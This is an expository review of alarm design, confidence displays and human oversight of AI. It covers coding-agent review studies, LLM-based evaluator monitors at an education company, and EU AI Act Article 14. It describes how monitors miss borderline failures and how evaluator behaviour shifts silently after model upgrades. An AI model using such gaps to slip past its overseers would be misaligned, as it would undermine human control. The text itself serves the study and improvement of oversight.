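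With the on/off alarm, the person adds almost nothing, because their own evidence is seldom strong enough to overturn a signal that is always given the same weight. An alarm with four grades achieves about 70% of the possible gain in d′, so a designer can get most of the benefit without displaying an exact probability.

These figures assume that the machine's errors and the operator's are independent, but Sorkin and Woods allowed for the two sharing some noise. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combined d′ in this example is exactly 2, and the operator adds nothing. An operator who can consult a second sensor therefore adds more than one who rereads the dial that set off the alarm.

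### Tests of graded alarms

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tried the idea on people who were doing a tracking task while also deciding whether four numbers on a display indicated a signal. A simulated monitoring system helped by showing how likely a signal was, through either the colour of a visual alarm or the words of a synthetic voice.

According to Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood alarm did not affect tracking, but it improved performance on the number task when tracking was hard. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, summarise the result more favourably, saying that performance improved on both tasks. On either account, people could use the grades without neglecting the tracking.

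Clark and Bustamante ran their own comparison of alarms that were all alike and alarms graded by how likely they were to be true. In a simple flight simulation, 40 students kept a drifting circle centred, managed fuel and decided whether to acknowledge or ignore engine alarms. Acknowledging an alarm opened a page of further engine data. Either 10% or 90% of the alarms were true.

When 10% were true, the students' accuracy score was 0.51 with plain alarms and 0.77 with graded ones. A score of 0.50 means no ability to tell true alarms from false, which is what one would expect when all alarms look the same. If the score is the average of the share of true alarms acknowledged and the share of false alarms ignored, as the published figures suggest, the students' responses to every 100 alarms were roughly these:

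| Alarm type | True alarms acknowledged (of 10) | False alarms acknowledged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 36 |
| Graded | 7 | 14 |

With graded alarms, students responded about half as often and caught more of the real faults. When 90% of alarms were true, grading made no difference, because students acknowledged nearly all alarms whether or not the alarms were graded.

Students with graded alarms still ignored about three true alarms in ten, presumably in many cases because the alarm indicated a low likelihood. This can be sensible, because the rule for answering alarms applies to each grade separately. An operator should ignore a grade that is true 5% of the time unless responding to one real event is worth making more than 19 wasted responses. But if operators ignore the lowest grade, they miss the real events in it, just as if the designer had raised the alarm's criterion. A designer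 who cannot accept those misses needs to make low-grade alarms quick to check or require a response to them.

Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments with student pilots are the main evidence against graded alarms. They compared the ordinary collision alert with a version that added an intermediate level, signalled by an amber border instead of a red one, or by a voice repeating "traffic" instead of the word "conflict". They expected pilots to divide their attention better with three levels, but found no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% larger with the three-level alert. In the second, pilots judged conflicts less accurately with it when tracking was hard.

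The counts of events in the two experiments suggest a reason. From them one can work out how often each signal went with a real conflict:

| Signal | Real conflicts, first experiment | Real conflicts, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels: alert | 78% | 72% |
| Two levels: silence | 29% | 18% |
| Three levels: top alert | 81% | 71% |
| Three levels: middle alert | 48% | 50% |
| Three levels: silence | 28% | 14% |

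The top alert was hardly more trustworthy than the ordinary one, and silence was only slightly safer. Pilots therefore had to interpret an extra signal that was right about half the time, and they gained very little certainty elsewhere. Grading alarms helps only if the machine can sort them into groups that differ in how often they are true, as it apparently could in Clark and Bustamante's simulation.

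### Confidence that changes during a flight

An aid can also show its confidence continuously. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 also saw a display of its current confidence.

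Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite control movements, so a pilot who persists with the wrong one makes the stall worse.

Both groups knew that the aid could be wrong, so a general warning cannot explain the difference. An overall accuracy figure is little help in a particular case. If an aid is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 65% in confusing ones, a pilot who knows only that it averages 80% will trust it too much in confusing conditions and too little in clear ones. The pilots with the updated display also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely afterwards. They had apparently learned more from the same number of flights, perhaps because an error made at low confidence is less surprising than one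 made at high confidence.

### Frost warnings with and without a probability

Weather services choose every day between giving advice and giving probabilities. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied this choice in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* with students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

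Most students also got advice from a computer aid, which recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of these groups saw the chance of frost as well. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the dissertation that contains the experiment, gives the results for 354 students. The last two columns of the table show the average expected cost per night of a student's decisions, so lower figures are better.

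| Advised salting from | Nights advised | False alarms | Frosts missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw the probability made better decisions at every level of advice. They also followed the 20% advice more often. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed 11 false alarms, had no significant effect on costs, trust or compliance. If a forecaster wants people to take warnings more seriously, adding the probability seems to work better than issuing fewer warnings.

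Students also showed a cry-wolf effect, following the 10% advice less than the 20% advice, as Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) emphasises. But the 10% advice was also worse. It recommended paying $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of as little as $500, so some of the drop in compliance may have been good judgment.

Showing the probability helped a little. Always following the 20% advice, the best available, would have had an expected cost of $920 a night, compared with $1,000 for salting every night. Students who got this advice without the probability did worse than if they had salted every night, and those who also saw the probability did only $9 better than salting every night. Both groups often overrode the advice, perhaps because 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt turned out to be unnecessary.

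Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that the better format for a forecast depends on what people would do without one. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or took the risk. Some had to pay 25 tokens to avoid it and others 75. The chance of loss varied but averaged 50%, so without a forecast it was best to pay 25 tokens but not 75. In their main study, 240 students saw the probability, a recommendation, both or neither.

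Recommendations were better than probabilities at keeping people to their usual action when it was right, but worse at getting them to depart from it. Recommendations sounded equally certain whether the odds were close or overwhelming, so people lost faith in them when they turned out wrong. An 80% forecast already allows for the one case in five when nothing happens. Students who saw both the recommendation and the probability got most of the advantages of each. In a second study, people received an explanation of how the recommendations followed from the risks, but there was little evidence that this could replace showing the probability.

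To follow an alarm for a rare event, people have to depart from what they usually do, so these results favour showing a probability along with the recommended action. But the students had time to read a number, while a pilot facing a collision may have only seconds.

### Confidence scores from AI

Many AI systems calculate a probability for each answer, so a designer can display it with almost no extra work. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing this probability helps people use an imperfect system. In the study, 272 people judged from facts such as age, education and job whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

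| Help given | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answers would have scored 80% by copying every one. Those who also saw case-by-case information did better than either the AI or people working alone. As with the icing aid, the overall accuracy figure added little. Two independent judges who were right 78% and 80% of the time could in theory reach about 87% together, but here the person and the AI used much the same facts, so they had less to gain from combining their judgments.

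Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that four had suitably low confidence scores and four had misleadingly high ones. Compared with people who saw only the answers, those who also saw the scores followed the wrong answers less often when the score was low and more often when it was high. They were using the scores sensibly, since they could not know which high ones were misleading.

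Confidence scores can fail when a person most needs them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. Teams answered a question themselves, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two agents before deciding. One question asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

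When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers was hardly better than chance. Poor calibration was part of the problem, but even a well-calibrated score would be too high then, because a knowledgeable person's disagreement is evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is 90% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question, and someone who is right 80% of the time independently gives the opposite answer. The odds that the AI is right fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of about 69%. People therefore need to treat the score as one piece of evidence rather than as the final probability.

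Agreement with an AI teammate could also mislead the teams. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI teammates agreed with it, the team failed to benefit from a correct AI suggestion 64.5% of the time.

### Does better calibration change what people do?

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make more use of a probability once it is accurate. In their study, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and 175 saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay a loan. Each person went through 20 cases, rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan, and then learned what had happened.

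Calibrating the model reduced the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. This had almost no effect on how closely people's actions followed the predictions, or on how much they said they trusted the model. That is not very surprising, because someone who would cancel a picnic at a 50% chance of rain should still cancel when a forecast of 85% is corrected to 76%. Calibration matters mainly when the probability is near the point where a person would switch actions.

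Nizri and colleagues got a larger effect by exaggerating the calibrated probabilities they displayed. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. To compensate, the researchers' formula displays an 80% chance as about 94% and a 10% chance as about 5%. People's actions then followed the predictions more closely in both tasks, although their stated trust still did not change.

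However, people can follow a prediction more closely without making better decisions. If a couple would move their wedding indoors at a 30% chance of rain, this formula would show them 26% and they would stay outside. Anyone who compares the displayed number with a threshold based on costs, as the road managers had to, needs the true probability. Exaggeration could also backfire over time if people noticed that events shown as 94% likely failed to happen one time in five.

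### Learning from an overcautious AI

The displays described so far were meant to improve decisions made with the machine's help. People may also pick up habits of judgment from the machine and keep them when they work without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 300 beginners, who estimated the probability that a photographed white blood cell was of a type that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and finally 180 with no AI and no feedback.

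The AI classified about 94% of cells correctly, and the researchers displayed its output in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted cell type.

Only the group that saw the AI's overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, a mean squared difference between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when people at the start called a cell 95% likely to be the cancer-related type, they were right only about 70% of the time. Afterwards, the group that had seen the overcautious probabilities was right about 83% of the time.

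All three groups began with about 70% of their classifications correct and improved by about three percentage points. The people who became better calibrated had learned to give less extreme answers in general, not to recognize which cells were hard to classify. It was as if they had copied the AI's level of certainty, which happened to suit beginners who were right 70% of the time. The recalibrated AI's nearly certain answers were justified, but a beginner who copied that certainty would have been overconfident.

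Watching such an AI might worsen the judgments of people who were already too cautious, like the conservative judges in Edwards's experiments. The experiment also covered only one task and one session, so the improvement may not last or carry over to other work. It does not support showing operators a falsely cautious number while they decide whether to act on an alarm, because the best action depends on the machine's real accuracy. A training programme could use the cautious display openly as an exercise and show accurate probabilities on the job.

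## Overseeing AI systems: a coding-agent experiment, an alert stream and a European law

A confidence score can help people judge a short answer, such as the name of a chemical element. Many AI systems now write whole programs, reports or lesson plans, and someone has to decide whether each one is good enough to use. A single probability helps less with these, because one wrong line can make a 200-line program fail.

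### How AI output differs from a dial

An operator can tell within half a second whether a pressure gauge's reading is safe, because the gauge shows one pointer and a marked limit. A program or essay written by an AI system has no such indicator and can be wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand, so the person overseeing the system has to think of a possible mistake before they can look for it.

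The mistakes are also harder to see, because a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Fluent writing therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's opinion of whether the answer is right.

Checking an AI system's work can take as long as doing the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had marked students' answers, giving them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often went through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. By the square-root formula for the best interval between looks, a check that takes five minutes instead of 0.4 seconds should happen about one twenty-seventh as often, if nothing else differs, so errors go unnoticed for about 27 times as long.

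The error rate can also change without warning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the new difficulties of overseeing AI. Others are that the systems are opaque and probabilistic, and that they increasingly carry out several steps on their own. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and an overseer who relies on experience with the old version may then trust the new one too much or too little.

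### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice plausible mistakes in the output of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on request. Thirty-six people who knew the programming language Python, most of them at an intermediate level, each did six tasks with the agent. Each task required one short piece of code, for instance to total the bills of a club's members.

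The experimenters controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, its code was correct. In two, the code failed visibly, because an automatic check rejected it and a comment described the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, so it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the check before they could hand it in, but the experimenters told them in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

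The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round. The order varied between participants, but each person had the same order in both rounds. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how much the rate varied by defect. The last column gives participants' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the code met all the requirements.

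| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Fixed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
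| Merge duplicate labels | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

### Checks that could not find the defect

These misses are errors of omission, since participants overlooked something that the automatic check had not flagged. But few participants simply relied on the check. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something more, such as running an example or asking the agent whether the code was right. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

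| Where the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

The billing task shows why general checks failed. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal that the code ignored refunds. To find the error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero. Asking the agent to check its own code may add little, like adding a second gauge that shares a sensor with the first.

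Most people looked, but fewer than half the attempts produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35 attempts that did, the participant misread the evidence, as some of the Berlin students may have done.

Measuring people's attention is therefore less informative than it was with dials. Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their pulse, but neither measure reliably distinguished successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. The time spent on a task did, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

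### Confidence after a failed review

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. These ratings are not probabilities, so they have no exact calibration score. They also had little sensitivity, averaging almost as high for failures as for successes (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

Participants had some idea of how well they had checked. They rated how thoroughly they had examined the agent's suggestions at 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. They seem to have known that they had checked less, but they were not much less sure of the result. A manager who wants to know which work needs a second look may therefore learn more by asking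 reviewers how thoroughly they checked than how sure they are. The answers are useful mainly for comparing reviews by the same person, because some people give high ratings to everything.

Whether the participants were wrong to stop checking depends on how often they should have expected passing programs to be wrong. The automatic check passed all the correct code and all the silent defects, so a pass did not help tell them apart. Half of the agent's programs that passed the check at first were wrong. At that rate, if five extra minutes of checking are enough to find any defect, they are worthwhile when a defect would otherwise waste more than ten minutes. If only one passing program in 50 were wrong, a defect would have to waste more than about four hours.

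Someone used to a reliable agent could therefore reasonably have stopped early in the first round, and even felt confident. Participants also had little at stake, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. High confidence is harder to defend in the second round, because most participants had just learned that one of their solutions was wrong even though it had passed the check.

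They checked better after that. They fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although they did some extra checking about as often as before, in about 92% of cases. They chose more relevant tests and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so it became more accurate only because they succeeded more often.

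Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These percentages are not estimates of how often programmers catch defects at work, because real projects are larger than these short exercises and today's agents make different mistakes from the ones the researchers planted.

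### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9%). The failure seems to have made people careful until a single success undid the effect. If so, they gave that success too much weight, since one correct answer is weak evidence of reliability.

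The sample is too small to settle this. Only six people contributed the 11 cases, and only two of the six programming tasks appeared in both groups. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but those six people may differ from the twelve others in many ways. The fixes in the two groups also total 13, while the paper's overall figure of 40% for defects that followed a visible failure implies 14.

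Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 14 of 36, or 39%, which gives more reason for doubt. If a visible failure made people more careful for a while, their fix rate should afterwards have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. The 50% is also not clearly higher than 39%. Chance could explain the 9%, since 11 independent attempts at a true rate of 39% would produce one success or none about 4% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call the result suggestive.

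### Four thousand flags, 24 of them true

No one can read every output of a system with millions of users, so companies use other AI systems to pick out the outputs that people should read. Millions of teachers use MagicSchool's AI tools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this screening went wrong there and how the team tried to fix it.

MagicSchool has 21 automated evaluators in this system. Each is a language model with written instructions for recognising one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a mishandled safety problem. It reads a response, passes or fails it and gives a reason. Human analysts read the failed responses and decide whether to change the product. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen, so the evaluators do not block anything.

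Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced about 140,000 failures. The team had a second model check these failures, and it did not confirm 94% of them. The team then chose the best model for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted. It also ran most evaluators several times, up to five, on the same response and flagged the response only if it failed every run.

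The table compares the evaluators before and after these changes on the same 2,482 artificial test cases. The last row assumes that an analyst needs three minutes to read a flag.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| True flags | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False flags for each true one | 166 | 1.05 |
| Time to read them all | 200 hours | 4.4 hours |

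Before the changes, reading every flag was worthwhile only if finding a true failure was worth more than 166 wasted readings, so an analyst who ignored the stream could have been acting sensibly. Now finding a true failure has to be worth only slightly more than one wasted reading. At three minutes a flag, an analyst who reads them all finds a true failure about every six minutes instead of every eight hours.

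A stricter criterion normally reduces hits as well as false alarms, yet the number of true flags rose. The evaluators may have become more sensitive, since the team also changed the models and strengthened some of the instructions. But the two counts are not fully comparable, because people examined all 88 later flags, whereas the team used fixed rules to reject many of the earlier ones. If those rules wrongly rejected 19 of the 3,978 flags counted as false, the increase in true flags would disappear. The improvement in positive predictive value is far too large for such errors to explain.

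### What the analyst may lose

Requiring every run to agree removes a much larger share of true borderline failures than of severe ones. Suppose five runs make independent errors, and each catches a severe failure 99.5% of the time and a borderline failure half the time. All five will agree on about 98% of the severe failures but only 3% of the borderline ones. Runs of the same model share many of their errors, so the real loss is probably smaller, but it will still mostly affect borderline failures.

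To check that the final evaluators still caught severe failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 cases with unmistakable failures, and the evaluators caught all of them. Some evaluators had as few as 12 such cases, however, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 74%. The team did not measure how many moderate failures the evaluators now miss. When the runs disagree, the case goes to a separate, lower-priority list, which an analyst with spare time could sample. Rohlfs and colleagues say this arrangement would be unsuitable for moderating conversations as they happen.

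The 48.9% may also be too high for ordinary use. The team adjusted the evaluators on the same cases it used to test them, and it designed those cases to be difficult. If real responses fail a tenth as often, and the evaluators wrongly flag good ones as often as they did in the test, only about 9% of flags will be true. But easier cases might produce fewer false flags, which would raise that figure.

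An analyst who gets few flags may assume that the product is working well. This is risky if the evaluators can change. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The responses were no less accurate than before, but the team had to spend time finding that out. A change in the other direction would be harder to notice, because the flags would stop. Running a fixed set of known failures through the evaluators after every upgrade would reveal both kinds of change.

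### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, education and policing. According to the summary in myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system.

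The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for unexpected behaviour. The developer must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because two people working together may do little better than one, as Skitka's pairs of students showed.

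The article does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that mark exams, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the human oversight duties did not change.

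One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Companies therefore still have no official standard for what counts as effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

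### Does awareness of a bias reduce it?

Critics of the Act doubt that making people aware of the bias will achieve much. People trust a system more when it is more accurate, and people who trust a system more are less likely to notice when it fails. The bias might therefore grow as systems improve, even if everyone has heard of it.

Several results support the critics. Skitka's students often followed their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning, and the programmers missed most of the silent defects although they knew that the automatic check was only basic. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, which awareness does not reduce, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

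However, Skitka's students obeyed fewer wrong instructions after an explanation of automation errors, and warnings about AI mistakes have had some success in recent experiments. But the explanation did not reduce errors of omission. Awareness seems to help people doubt an output in front of them more than it helps them look for problems that nobody has flagged, such as silent defects.

People who receive only a general warning also do not know which outputs to doubt, so they may reject more of the correct ones. They need information about the particular case or the system's typical mistakes to distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. The article's requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations may therefore matter more than the part about automation bias. The programmers improved after seeing how their own work had failed, which gave them more specific information than a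 warning would.

Overseers also need enough skill to recognise a mistake, and using AI may weaken that skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it, but they say long-term evidence on such effects is lacking. They also report that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, and that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract some mental shortcuts. But people often use AI to save effort, so they may resist a safeguard that requires more of it.

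Bengio and colleagues list "reliance drills" among their remedies, in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely on AI too much. It could plant known errors in the work that reviewers see. These would also remind reviewers that errors occur, as artificial signals did for people in the vigilance experiments. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 26% and 54%. The organisation would need to plant many kinds of error, because the programmers' success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect.
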